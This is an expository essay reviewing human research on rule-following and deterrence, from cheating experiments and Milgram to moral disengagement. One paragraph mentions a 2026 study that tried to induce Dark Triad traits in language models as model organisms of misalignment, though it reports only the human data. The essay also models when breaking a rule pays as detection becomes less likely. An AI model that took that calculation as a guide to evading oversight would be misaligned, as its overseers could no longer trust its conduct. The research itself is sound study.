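Suppose breaking a rule brings a gain of 100 and the penalty is 400. At a 50% chance of detection, the expected punishment is 200, so a calculating person complies. At 10%, it is 40, so breaking the rule brings an average net gain of 60. The threshold is 25%, where the expected punishment equals the gain, or 20% if offenders who are caught must also return what they took. Raising the penalty to 800 would lower the 25% threshold to 12.5%, but no penalty deters a calculating person who is certain of escaping detection. The decision depends on the person's own estimate of the chance of detection, which may be wrong.

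Someone with an acquired moral constraint has another reason to comply. One can model a weak constraint as guilt that the person feels whether or not anyone finds out. If the guilt offsets 60 of the 100 gained by breaking the rule, the expected punishment has to offset only the remaining 40, and the threshold probability of detection falls from 25% to 10%. If the guilt offsets more than 100, the person complies even when detection is impossible. Weighing guilt against gain in this way is a simplification, since some people would refuse however large the gain.

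An impulsive person may know the penalty but give it little weight because it comes later. If a penalty of 400 feels like 80, it can't outweigh an immediate gain of 100.

| Chance of detection | Calculating | Guilt worth 60 | Full constraint | Impulsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Complies | Complies | Complies | Breaks the rule |
| 30% | Complies | Complies | Complies | Breaks the rule |
| 20% | Breaks the rule | Complies | Complies | Breaks the rule |
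| 5% | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule | Complies | Breaks the rule |

Researchers who study fairness in economic games sort people into similar types. *Neural signatures of different behavioral types in fairness norm compliance* distinguishes people who comply voluntarily, those who comply to avoid sanctions, and those who do not comply.

If people differ in this way, honesty-humility should matter most when someone could exploit others and get away with it. According to *Situational affordances for prosocial behaviour* (2019), earlier research found that it predicts considerate behaviour most strongly where exploitation is possible. Hilbig, Zettler and Heydasch (2012), in *Personality, Punishment and Public Goods*, also link honesty-humility to how far people shift towards cooperation when others can punish free riders. However, Popov (2024), in *The core tendencies underlying prosocial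 behavior*, reports that unconditional concern for others predicted considerate choices in only one of two games that allowed exploitation.

### Sharing money under threat

*The Neural Signature of Social Norm Compliance* (Spitzer, Fischbacher and colleagues, 2007) compared how people share money with and without a threat of punishment. Male students in a brain scanner divided 100 units of money with an anonymous partner. Both players also held 25 units in reserve, according to *The Enforcer* (2007), a blog post that quotes the researchers' methods. In some rounds the partner had to accept whatever the student gave. In others the partner could spend the reserve to punish the student, who lost five units for each one spent. A partner who spent all 25 could therefore take away all 125 units held by a student who had shared nothing.

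The students gave away less than 10% of the money on average when there was no threat of punishment, and split it almost equally when there was (Scientific American's *Why the Brain Follows the Rules*). Students with high Machiavellianism scores gave less than the others when they could not be punished, gave enough to avoid punishment when they could, and earned the most overall. Ernst Fehr, the senior researcher, told the magazine that these students "seem to have a fine sense of when punishment is in the air".

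We would expect this of people who calculate, but most of the other students probably calculated too. Makwana, Grön and colleagues (2015), in *A Neural Mechanism of Strategic Social Choice under Sanction-Induced Norm Compliance*, had 47 men play the same game, about half of them against a computer that punished as human partners had. Punishment fell steadily as the men gave more and stopped once they gave over half, so sharing was the best way to make money. The amounts they gave to the computer and to human partners did not differ significantly. Since nobody owes a computer a fair share, fear of losing money is enough to explain much of the generosity.

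The students may also have seen nothing wrong with keeping the money when no punishment was possible. *Why the Brain Follows the Rules* suggests that control over the money gives a player higher status, and that people may accept an unequal split from someone with that status. If so, the high scorers did not break a norm by keeping more money in the rounds without punishment.

The evidence for the link with Machiavellianism also comes from very few people, 23 students according to Scientific American's *Crime and Punishment*. In a group that small, a correlation must reach about 0.41 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could detect only large effects and would tend to exaggerate any it found. Makwana and colleagues did not relate giving to Machiavellianism, and their sample may overlap with the earlier one, so their results are not a replication of the link.

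Other games give some indirect support for the calculating rule. In *Machiavellianism and Reciprocity* (Szijjártó, 2018), 80 students played a trust game for real money. One player could send money to a stranger, who then decided how much to return. High scorers sent about as much as other people but returned less. That fits the rule, since a player who has already received the money loses nothing by keeping it. *Caring across Boundaries versus Keeping Boundaries Intact* also cites an experiment in which high scorers made more money in a group game by watching the other players and adjusting their own moves.

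### Cheating when the risk changes

In the sharing game, the partner always saw how much the student gave. Jones and Paulhus came closer to testing the formula by varying the risk of detection. They recruited workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and offered them a bonus for winning a coin toss. They told the workers that a software glitch let them flip the coin more than once, and asked them to flip only once to be fair. Anyone who flipped again was cheating, and the researchers had rigged the coin to lose twice and win on the third flip.

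In their first experiment, 13% of the 292 participants cheated when there was almost no risk. Cheating correlated 0.18 with Machiavellianism, 0.21 with narcissism and 0.23 with psychopathy. When the researchers analysed the three traits together, none had a significant effect of its own, which is common when traits overlap so much.

The second experiment had 441 participants. Half the conditions used the low-risk message again. In the other half, the researchers warned of random checks and said they would reject the work of anyone who flipped twice. Rejected work harms a worker's record on the site and can keep them from getting future jobs, while the bonus was worth about 25 cents. The warning reduced cheating from 17% to 10%.

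| Trait | Correlation with cheating, low risk | Correlation with cheating, high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.21 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Psychopathy | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The more Machiavellian workers tended to cheat when it was safe, but not when it could put their record at risk. Psychopathic traits predicted cheating about equally well in both conditions. This difference is the clearest evidence that the two traits lead to different kinds of rule-breaking, and it fits the calculating and impulsive columns of the earlier table.

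But the result is fragile. The test of whether risk changed the effect of Machiavellianism, which took all three traits into account, gave a p-value of 0.045, just under the usual limit of 0.05. A simple comparison of the correlations 0.21 and 0.05 gives a p-value of about 0.09 if the two groups were about the same size. Only about 20 people cheated at high risk. In that condition, the difference between psychopathy and Machiavellianism was not quite significant (p = 0.08), and neither was the effect of psychopathy once the researchers allowed for the other traits (p = 0.069).

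Jones and Paulhus also asked whether Machiavellian people hold back from cheating through deliberate self-control. They had some of 501 participants watch a short foreign-language video while ignoring the subtitles, which was meant to weaken their self-control. Machiavellian participants then cheated more than they otherwise would have (p = 0.03). If this is right, they are tempted in much the same way as psychopathic people but usually stop themselves. But researchers have had trouble replicating the finding that such brief efforts weaken self-control, so this experiment adds only a little evidence.

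A further experiment made it harder for participants to excuse what they did. The researchers rigged a guessing game so that everyone won exactly one round, then asked 254 participants how many rounds they had won, claiming to have no way of looking it up. Only 21 exaggerated. Machiavellianism and psychopathy again looked alike when the risk of detection seemed low, as each correlated 0.24 with lying, while narcissism had almost no relation to it.

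Results from schools and universities are less consistent. *The Dark Tetrad and academic dishonesty* reviews ten studies of cheating and reports that both psychopathy and Machiavellianism were usually associated with more cheating. Psychopathy had the strongest link in several of the studies, but in two others Machiavellianism was the only dark trait that clearly predicted cheating or approval of it. Jones and Paulhus cite evidence that Machiavellian students prefer plagiarism to copying in exams. That may be because an invigilator can see someone copying, but the researchers did not set the risk of detection themselves.

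### Accepting harm without telling more lies

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, tested 318 people online before trying to induce Dark Triad traits in language models. The 277 who completed every task answered questions about empathy and moral dilemmas, gambled, and played games of strategy and deception. The researchers then used a statistical method to select only the measures that help predict each trait.

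Machiavellianism was associated with lower empathy and a greater willingness to harm someone for a larger benefit. This willingness was the only significant positive predictor, with a standardised coefficient of 0.13 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). Willingness to do harm without such a benefit had a coefficient of only 0.01. This pattern could reflect calculation, though people can also accept a sacrifice because they care about those it would save.

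The deception game gave Machiavellian participants a more direct chance to profit from breaking a rule. In three rounds, a false message would raise their own payoff and lower a stranger's. The number of lies told in these rounds did not help predict Machiavellianism, although Jones and Paulhus had linked Machiavellianism to lying. It did help predict narcissism, but the overall model for narcissism predicted new cases worse than guessing the average. Everyone received $15 for taking part, so participants may have had little reason to lie. None of the tasks varied the risk of detection, so they did not test whether Machiavellian people cheat mainly when they feel safe.

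### What a clean record can hide

An impulsive thief usually has a record of warnings, lost jobs or arrests, but a calculating employee, like the prudent bookkeeper, may have none. Suppose a firm has 100 employees, each of whom could gain 100 by stealing and would face a penalty of 400 if caught. Ninety have a firm moral constraint and ten calculate. While auditors catch 30% of thefts, nobody steals. If the firm cuts spending on auditing and the detection rate falls to 20%, all ten start stealing, and the firm could not have identified them from their past conduct.

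Real people differ in how they judge the odds and how much they fear punishment, so the change would be less sudden. Colleagues may also notice something before then. *Angels and Demons* reports that supervisors usually rate highly Machiavellian employees less favourably than others, even though they can perform well. But a supervisor may well dislike a manipulative colleague without knowing whether that person would steal.

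The coin-toss experiment shows the same problem on a small scale. Machiavellianism explained about 0.25% of the variation in cheating among workers who expected checks, and about 4% among those who felt safe. The conduct of the first group therefore revealed almost nothing about the trait. Even the 4% is modest, and most people with high scores probably did not cheat. But an employer who had watched only the first group would have had no reason to expect any difference in the second.

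## How far ordinary people keep rules, and when they stop

Most people score low on psychopathy and Machiavellianism, but some of them would still break a rule if they could do so safely. Economists and psychologists have tested this by letting people gain a little money if they jump a red light, misreport a die roll or keep a lost wallet.

### The traffic-light experiments

In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) tested 14,034 people, most of them American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In the main task, each participant moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then over a finishing line. Participants started with $1 and lost 5 cents every second. They read that finishing sooner paid more, but also that "the rule is to wait until the traffic light turns green", which took 12 seconds. According to the paper's supplement, those who waited typically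 earned 35 cents and those who jumped the light 85 cents.

Seventy percent of participants waited for the green light, even though they were alone and anonymous, faced no penalty for breaking the rule, and would have hurt nobody by doing so. The share fell to 58% when the researchers first checked that participants understood how much waiting would cost them. In an abstract version, where participants had to wait for a cross to disappear, 60% still kept the rule, so habits from real roads do not explain the result.

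In a later attempt in 2021, only 25% of 381 participants kept the rule, far below the usual rate. The researchers discount this result because 60% of the participants used internet addresses that probably concealed their location, and 40% said they had done a similar task before. These are good reasons for doubt, but even among people who said the task was new to them, only 32% kept the rule, so the usual rates may not hold for every group of online workers.

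Since the rule served no purpose, concern for others cannot explain why people kept it. But keeping a purposeless rule is also weak evidence of a moral constraint, and some participants may just have done what an experimenter asked. Gächter and colleagues accept this, but reply that every rule is a demand for certain behaviour, and that they wanted to measure people's willingness to meet such demands.

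### Types of rule-followers

The researchers' framework, CRISP, explains conformity to rules through respect for the rule itself, incentives, social expectations and concern for others ("social preferences"). In the basic task, only respect for the rule and social expectations gave people a reason to wait.

An unconditional rule-follower keeps a rule whatever others do or think about it, while a conditional rule-follower keeps it only if enough others keep it or disapprove of breaking it. To separate the two, the researchers asked another 317 people what they would do in five scenarios. For about half of them, the scenarios differed in how many others disapproved of breaking the rule, from at most 20% to more than 80%. For the rest, the scenarios differed in how many others kept it. One of the five answers determined each person's pay.

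| Response across the five scenarios | Told how many others disapprove | Told how many others keep the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always kept the rule | 19% | 20% |
| Kept it once enough others disapproved or complied | 30% | 31% |
| Always broke it | 29% | 34% |
| No consistent pattern | 22% | 15% |

Each column is based on about 160 people, so the percentages could easily be off by six or seven points. Far too many people always broke the rule for most of them to be psychopaths, and many of them may well keep rules that have an obvious purpose.

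Further experiments gave people more reasons to wait. In one condition, breaking the rule cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross. Two others kept this penalty and added a chance that a computer would check whether the participant had broken the rule and, if so, take away the whole bonus.

| Consequence of breaking the rule | Share who kept it |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Red Cross loses $1 | 61% |
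| Red Cross loses $1, and a 10% chance of losing the bonus | 62% |
| Red Cross loses $1, and a 90% chance of losing the bonus | 78% |

The donation made surprisingly little difference. Nearly four in ten people still took an extra 50 cents when it cost a charity a dollar, although some may not have cared about that charity.

The punishment results can be compared with the calculating rule from the discussion of Machiavellianism. Someone who waits at the light gets 35 cents for certain, while someone who jumps it gets 85 cents, or nothing if the computer checks. Jumping therefore earns more on average unless the chance of a check is above 59% (1 − 35/85). It earns an average of about 77 cents when that chance is 10% and about 9 cents when it is 90%, so a purely calculating person would jump in the first case and wait in the second. Compliance rose by 16 percentage points between the two, so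 roughly one person in six seems to have behaved this way. A much larger group waited even when jumping earned more on average, and 22% jumped even with a 90% chance of losing their bonus. Some of that 22% may have been gambling or defiant.

### How rule-breaking spreads

If many people are conditional rule-followers, seeing others break a rule should make them more likely to break it too. Gächter and colleagues tested this by having people repeat the traffic-light task while watching recordings of up to six earlier participants. With no peers to watch, 77% kept the rule on this second attempt. A single rule-breaker among two or more peers lowered compliance by about eight percentage points. When all six peers broke the rule, 55% of participants still kept it. Watching only rule-keepers raised compliance slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance.

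People who had seen more violations by peers were still more likely to break the rule on a third attempt, when they were alone again. Other participants rated breaking the rule as less inappropriate after seeing peers do it.

Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025), in *Group identity and peer effects in rule-following*, tested whether the effect of seeing a rule broken depends on who breaks it. They divided 7,033 people into two groups by whether they saw the dress in a well-known photograph as blue and black or as white and gold. Even with groups this trivial, people in a pilot study gave more money to members of their own group. Participants then moved a circle up a Y-shaped path. One branch paid $1 and the other 50 cents, and the rule was to take the 50-cent branch. Before choosing, they watched seven earlier participants. Compliance was 60.2% when all seven had kept the rule and 54.5%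 when one had broken it.

One violation lowered compliance by 8 points in groups made up entirely of the participant's own side, and by 5.6 points in groups made up entirely of the other side. Chance could easily produce that difference. But with about 700 people in each condition, the margin of error on the difference is about seven points either way, so group identity could still have a moderate effect. People might also react differently to an outsider who breaks a rule their group cares about.

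Rule-breaking can spread when people have different thresholds for joining in. One person breaks a rule, which is enough for someone who needs only one example, and those two are enough for a third person. Whether compliance collapses depends on how many people keep the rule whatever others do. In the CRISP scenarios, 28.5% of people said they would keep the rule if at most a fifth of others did, and 56% if more than four-fifths did. If the response rose in a straight line between those points and everyone kept adjusting to what the others did last time, compliance would fall from 60% to about 46%, then 41%, and settle at about 38%.

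This rough calculation probably underestimates compliance in the task, since people complied more when they watched real rule-breakers than when they answered questions about imaginary ones. But it shows how unconditional rule-followers, though a minority, can stop a decline, because their example leads some conditional rule-followers to keep complying.

### Cheating on a die roll

Lying for money is closer to an ordinary moral violation than jumping an imaginary light. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, asked students in Zurich to roll a die in private and report the result. A report of one to five paid that number of Swiss francs, and a six paid nothing. The researchers could never know what any individual had rolled, but with a fair die and honest reports, each payoff should appear about 16.7% of the time. These were the claims of 389 students who had not done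 the task before:

| Francs claimed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of students | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |

The share of honest students can be estimated from the 6.4% who claimed zero. If nobody lies to lose money, everyone who claimed zero had rolled a six. Honest students should roll a six one time in six, so their share is about 6 × 6.4%, or 39%.

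Students who always claim the maximum should produce extra fives. Fives made up 35.0% of reports, 18.3 points more than the 16.7% expected by chance. A sixth of the students who always claim the maximum would roll a five anyway, so the excess includes only five-sixths of them. Multiplying it by 6/5 gives 22% of all students. This is an upper limit, because some of the extra fives may have come from people who lie only when the lie is small.

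That leaves about 39% who lied only in part, or would lie after some rolls and not others. The excess of fours is the clearest evidence of this group, since someone who cared only about money would never claim a four. Discover's *The Many Kinds of Dishonesty* describes a later study in which 172 volunteers rolled a virtual die on a website that secretly recorded the results. Sixty percent were less than fully honest, which supports the overall estimate.

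People who lie about a die roll might claim four francs instead of five because it looks less suspicious. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi asked 41 newcomers to guess how others had reported, and 25 expected fewer fours than an honest group would produce, so a false four hides a lie quite well. But lying hardly changed when students returned their unclaimed coins in sealed envelopes that nobody could trace to them. They may have wanted to look honest to themselves, a motive that also helps explain why people make excuses. Some may just have disliked seeming greedy. When the researchers removed the die and let 34 students choose any payment up to five francs, five took less than the maximum.

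Honesty fell among students who took part a second time. Of the 111 who did, 52% claimed four or five francs the first time and 77% the second. By the same calculations, 27% were honest the second time and up to 42% were full liars. Other studies have not found this effect of repetition.

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies of this type, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. That average could come from a few people telling big lies or many people telling small ones, so it does not mean that three-quarters of them were honest. Raising the potential gain as high as $50 made almost no difference, and people who reported repeatedly within a study tended to claim slightly less.

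Abeler and colleagues also ran new experiments to find out why people don't lie more. In one, people drew from an urn, reported the result, and earned more for reporting one of the two possible results. When the researchers raised the true share of high-paying draws from 10% to 60%, the estimated share of people who lied about a low draw rose by almost 30 percentage points. A high claim is less suspicious when high draws are common. People also lied less when a computer recorded the true draw, even though the researchers could not identify them. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. If so, people in these experiments would have lied more had they been certain that a lie would look innocent.

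*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) compared different kinds of task across 565 experiments. About half of participants lied when they reported die rolls, sent misleading messages to another player, or marked their own number puzzles, but only about 30% lied about a coin toss. Claims were also more inflated for die rolls, where the average went 30% of the way from the honest average to the maximum, compared with 17% for the puzzles. Few people solve every puzzle, so claiming to have done so is hard to believe.

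Gerlach and colleagues found that the personal differences they could measure had only small effects on lying. Some 42% of men and 38% of women lied, and each additional year of age lowered the chance of lying by about 0.3 percentage points. The setting mattered more. Lying was about 15 percentage points less common in field experiments than in laboratories, after allowing for the type of task and other differences. They also found signs of publication bias, so none of these figures is exact.

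### Lost wallets and differences between countries

In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) tested people who did not know they were in an experiment. Assistants walked into banks, hotels, post offices and similar places in 355 cities in 40 countries, handed an employee a wallet they said they had found on the street, and left. Each of the 17,303 transparent wallets contained a shopping list and the supposed owner's email address, and nearly all had a key. The researchers counted how many employees wrote to the owner.

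Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those containing the local equivalent of $13.45. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, where some wallets contained $94.15, the reporting rate rose from 46% with no money to 61% with $13.45 and 72% with $94.15.

A group of 299 Americans predicted the opposite, guessing that reporting in their country would fall from 73% to 55% as the sum in the wallet rose. Leading academic economists also expected a slight fall. Fear of being caught does not seem to explain the result, because security cameras and bystanders made little difference to the effect of money. When the researchers collected a sample of the reported wallets, they got back over 98% of the money, so employees were not reporting wallets and keeping the cash.

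Concern for the owner partly explains why people report lost wallets. Wallets containing a key, useful only to the owner, were 9 percentage points more likely to be reported than wallets with the same money and no key. In a separate survey, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it contained more money. More money can therefore increase both the temptation to keep a wallet and the reluctance to do so. Up to about $94, reluctance seems to have grown faster, though a much larger sum might reverse this.

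Someone who doesn't report a lost wallet may not have stolen it, because writing to a stranger takes some effort and an empty wallet is not worth stealing. In a 2023 replication in China, many employees who never sent an email had kept the wallet safe for its owner. Reporting rates, which ranged from 14% to 76% across countries, may therefore differ partly for reasons other than theft.

Die-roll studies show smaller differences between countries. In Abeler and colleagues' analysis, adding country to a statistical model of people's claims raised the share of variation explained from 37% to 46%. In a 2016 study by Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz, 2,568 young people in 23 countries did the die-roll task. They claimed more in countries with more corruption, tax evasion and political fraud, but average claims were well short of the maximum everywhere. Officials and experts had produced the corruption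 data when the participants were children, so the participants' own cheating could not have caused the corruption. Growing up among rule-breakers may have made them less honest, though something else about those countries could have caused both the rule-breaking and the higher claims.

### Whether honesty is a stable trait

All these experiments show what share of people kept a rule on one occasion, but not whether the same people would keep a different rule on another day. In 1928 the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May reported tests that gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to copy answers, peek during a test they were supposed to do with their eyes shut, exaggerate their athletic results, or take coins. The average correlation between one test and another was only about 0.23. Many children who cheated in the classroom did not steal, and Hartshorne and May concluded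 that honesty was mostly a set of habits tied to particular situations.

Walter Mischel extended this argument to personality in general in 1968. He reviewed many kinds of behaviour and found that correlations between what people did in one situation and what they did in another rarely exceeded 0.3.

More recent experiments on rule-following fit that figure. In *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty*, Gross and De Dreu (2020) asked 65 people to sort 30 balls according to a rule that cost them money. About a week later, those who had followed the rule more closely tended to claim less for a die roll, with a correlation of −0.29. People are more consistent when the task stays the same. Gächter and colleagues cite a study in which people's tendency to follow the ball-sorting rule was stable over a month.

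Hoyer, Sijtsema and colleagues (2025) gave the traffic-light task to 629 Dutch pupils aged 11 to 19 (*Determinants of Rule‐Breaking in Adolescence*). Pupils broke the rule much more often when the light turned yellow before green, even though the instructions still told them to wait for green. They also broke it more often when told that more of their peers did. Only 46.7% of pupils fell into the same behavioural type in both parts of the study.

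The main reply to Mischel is that a single act is a poor measure of anyone, just as a single question is a poor measure of mathematical ability. Seymour Epstein and other psychologists argued in the 1970s and 1980s that researchers should average behaviour over many occasions, so that accidents cancel out. If each test has a correlation of *r* with every other test, the correlation between two separate sets of *k* tests should be:

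kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If single tests correlate at *r* = 0.23, two sets of five tests would correlate at 0.60 and two sets of twenty at 0.86. So Hartshorne and May's own data are compatible with a fairly stable difference between more and less honest children. Personality questionnaires, which cover many occasions at once, also predict behavior to some extent. *Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness* reports that people who scored higher on honesty-humility claimed less in a die-roll task.

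Averaging a person's behavior over many occasions makes it possible to predict how often they will cheat over the next year, but it helps much less in predicting whether they will cheat tomorrow. Sometimes a single occasion matters, since a treasurer who is honest on 99 days out of 100 can still empty the account on the other day.

### Milgram's shocks and the hurried students

The best-known evidence that situations strongly affect what people do comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s. An experimenter told each participant to give another person an electric shock for every wrong answer in a memory test, and to increase the voltage each time. The other person was an actor who received no shocks but protested, screamed and eventually fell silent. If the participant hesitated, the experimenter told them to continue. Milgram recorded how many participants continued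 to the maximum of 450 volts. He usually tested 40 people in each condition.

| Condition | Share who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Participant hears the victim through a wall | 65% |
| Victim is in the same room | 40% |
| Participant has to force the victim's hand onto a plate | 30% |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | About 21% |
| Two other "participants" (actors) refuse to go on | 10% |
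| Participant chooses the voltage | 2.5% |

The last row suggests that few participants wanted to hurt anyone. Most had some constraint against harming a stranger, but it often gave way to an instruction. The habit of following rules, which is reassuring at the traffic light, made harm to the victim more likely here. When two other people refused, most participants stopped obeying too, so good examples can spread as well as bad ones.

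Ethical rules now prevent full replications of Milgram's experiment. In 2009 Jerry Burger stopped his version at 150 volts, where the victim first demands to be let out, and found that 70% of participants were ready to go on, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version. In a Polish study from 2017, 90% of 80 people pressed all ten buttons on a shorter scale. These studies confirm that most people obey at first, but they don't show whether 65% would go to the end today.

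Critics have also questioned what the participants believed. In Milgram's follow-up survey, only a little over half said they had fully believed the shocks were real. Gina Perry and colleagues reanalysed his records in 2020 and found that those who believed this were more likely to stop. If so, the 65% obedience rate overstates how many people would obey if they knew they were seriously hurting a stranger. Others argue that participants continued because they thought they were helping science, not out of blind obedience.

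In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson tested whether 40 students at a Princeton seminary would stop to help a stranger. Each student had to walk to another building to give a short talk, and on the way passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of those who thought they had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those who were just on time and 10% of those who were late. Some students were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured stranger. They helped more often than students with another topic (53% against 29%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

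These percentages are uncertain because the groups were small. Five of the eight unhurried students helped, compared with one of the ten who were late. The sample was also too small to show that the parable had no effect. In a 1978 follow-up by Batson and colleagues, being late reduced helping mainly when students believed that the experimenter badly needed their results. Some of the seminarians who walked past may therefore have felt torn between two obligations, rather than indifferent to the man.

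In 1983 David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the main effects in Milgram's work, the seminary study and other famous experiments into correlations. These ranged from about 0.36 to 0.42, only a little above the limit Mischel had given for correlations between personality and behavior. Critics had called correlations of that size too small to matter when they came from personality tests. Even in Milgram's basic condition, 35% of people refused to finish, although they were in the same room and had the same orders as the 65% who obeyed.

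### Dividing variation between person and situation

Psychologists now treat behaviour as a joint product of the person and the situation. If many people face the same set of situations, the variation in what they do can be divided into four parts: average differences between people, average differences between situations, the interaction of the two (a change of situation affects some people more than others), and chance.

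A small example uses the three consistent types from the traffic-light task, with 1 for keeping the rule and 0 for breaking it.

| | Few others keep the rule | Most others keep it | Person's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional rule-follower | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional rule-follower | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always breaks the rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Situation's average | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

Every entry differs from the overall average by 0.5, so the total variance is 0.5², or 0.25. The personal averages of 1, 0.5 and 0 have a variance of 0.167, which is 67% of the total. The averages for the two situations have a variance of 0.028, or 11%. The remaining 22% is the interaction between person and situation, because only the conditional rule-follower responds to what others do. Weighting the three types by how common they were when people learned how many others kept the rule changes the shares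 to about 62% for the person, 14% for the situation and 24% for the interaction.

Real behaviour is less consistent than this example suggests, because the example leaves out chance and because people who answer five similar questions in one sitting will look more consistent than they are. Hartshorne and May's tests were spread over different settings. If their average correlation of 0.23 held for every pair of tests, stable differences between children would explain about 23% of the variation within each test, and interaction and chance would explain the other 77%.

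The shares also depend on which situations the researcher includes. Adding a condition with a 90% chance of punishment would increase the share due to the situation, while testing everyone alone at the same red light would reduce it to zero. The proportion of people who break a rule also depends on the situations chosen. In Milgram's laboratory, the proportion who gave the maximum shock fell from 65% to 10% when two other people refused, although the same kind of people took part.

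## How people excuse their own wrongdoing

One of the four bookkeepers described earlier leaves the charity's money alone because he likes to think of himself as honest. He would not steal just because the auditors stopped coming, but he might if he had a good enough excuse. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people avoid condemning themselves for acts their own standards forbid.

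### Bandura's eight mechanisms

Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, argues that people who have adopted moral standards refrain from wrongdoing because they expect to condemn themselves for it. But this self-judgement is not automatic, and Bandura lists eight ways people prevent it. Three change how people see the act, two play down their own part in it, one plays down the harm, and two change how they see the victim.

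A fraud at a bank can illustrate all eight. In *Why Employees Do Bad Things*, Moore, Detert and colleagues (2012) asked MBA students to imagine being a junior trader whose supervisor wants them to fax fraudulent information to a client. Eighteen percent wrote that they would send it. The table lists invented thoughts, any of which could make sending the fax easier.

| Mechanism | What the trader might think |
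|---|---|
| Moral justification | Keeping this client will save my colleagues' jobs |
| Euphemism | I'm only managing the client's expectations |
| Advantageous comparison | Other traders hide losses ten times this size |
| Displaced responsibility | My boss ordered it, so it's her decision |
| Diffused responsibility | Five of us worked on these figures |
| Distorted consequences | A fund that big will never notice |
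| Dehumanisation | The client is just an account number |
| Blaming the victim | Anyone who doesn't check the figures deserves to lose |

Bandura considers the first three the most powerful in combination, because they can turn guilt into pride. A trader who believes the fax will save jobs may feel good about sending it. Displaced responsibility is usually less clear-cut than in the table. Bandura notes that people in authority seldom order wrongdoing openly. They hint at what they want and avoid asking questions, so that they can disclaim responsibility too.

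In a 1975 experiment, Bandura and two colleagues let participants punish a group of problem-solvers for poor work with electric shocks, though nobody actually received any. Participants chose stronger shocks when they shared responsibility for the shock level, and when the experimenters had described the problem-solvers as animal-like. Those who were personally responsible for shocking people described in human terms rarely made excuses, and disapproved of the punishment. The experiment is good evidence that shared responsibility and dehumanisation make people harsher. It is weaker evidence that they do so by stopping people from condemning themselves, because participants may have come up with their justifications afterwards.

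### Measuring the tendency to make excuses

Bandura expected some people to use these mechanisms more readily than others. Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues measured this tendency in children with 32 statements, such as "Some people deserve to be treated like animals" (*Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, 1996). Moore and colleagues wrote an adult version with eight statements, one for each mechanism, and compared the scores with several kinds of misconduct.

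| People tested | Misconduct | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | Their own reports of cheating, lying and stealing, a month later | 0.31 |
| MBA students | Saying they would send the fraudulent fax | 0.23 |
| Undergraduates | Saying they would blame a subordinate for a costly mistake to protect their own bonus | 0.23 |
| Employees | Unethical conduct at work, as reported by a supervisor | 0.47 |
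| Employees | Unethical conduct at work, as reported by a coworker | 0.52 |

Each extra point on the seven-point scale roughly doubled the odds that a student would send the fax. A standard test of moral reasoning did not predict the decision. The correlations for employees are the most convincing because they do not depend on people reporting their own misconduct, but the employees chose which coworker to invite. Across the four studies of misconduct, Moore and colleagues put the average correlation at 0.36 after correcting for measurement error, compared with 0.27 for Machiavellianism in an earlier meta-analysis. The margins of error overlap, so the questionnaire may not be the better predictor.

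Later reviews confirm the link between moral disengagement and wrongdoing. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences* (Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) found that people who disengage more also commit more misconduct at work, even after allowing for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, partly because they expect to feel less guilty. *Moral disengagement among children and youth* combined 27 samples with 17,776 participants aged 8 to 18 and found a correlation of 0.28 between disengagement and aggression, so disengagement accounts for about 8% of the variation in aggression. *Moral disengagement in youth* (Luo and Bussey, 2023), a review of 157 studies, also found a link with wrongdoing.

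These questionnaires can't easily distinguish people who excuse themselves from people with lower standards. Someone who agrees that small lies do no harm may be trying to feel less guilty about lying, or may never have thought small lies wrong. In a survey of 1,097 people, *Moral disengagement and willingness to behave unethically against ex-partner* found that moral disengagement correlated 0.53 with both psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Because of this overlap, a high disengagement score alone is poor evidence that a person has a working conscience and has learned to evade it.

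### Prison staff who carry out executions

Bandura's theory should apply most clearly to people whose work requires them to do something they would normally condemn. *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo, 2005) compared three groups of staff at prisons in three Southern US states. Execution team members relied more than the other groups on moral and economic justifications, denial of personal responsibility, and dehumanisation of the prisoners. Staff who comforted the families of the victims and the condemned prisoner rejected such reasoning. Guards who took no part in executions also rejected it, but less strongly.

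Execution teams divide their work in a way that spreads responsibility. In *Moral Disengagement in State Executions*, Bandura describes teams in which one person straps down the left leg, another the right leg, and so on. A guard at San Quentin in California, who had strapped prisoners' legs to the chair at 126 executions, said, "I wasn't the executioner." Support staff also became more disengaged as they took part in more executions, which Bandura attributes to hearing the victims' families describe the murders.

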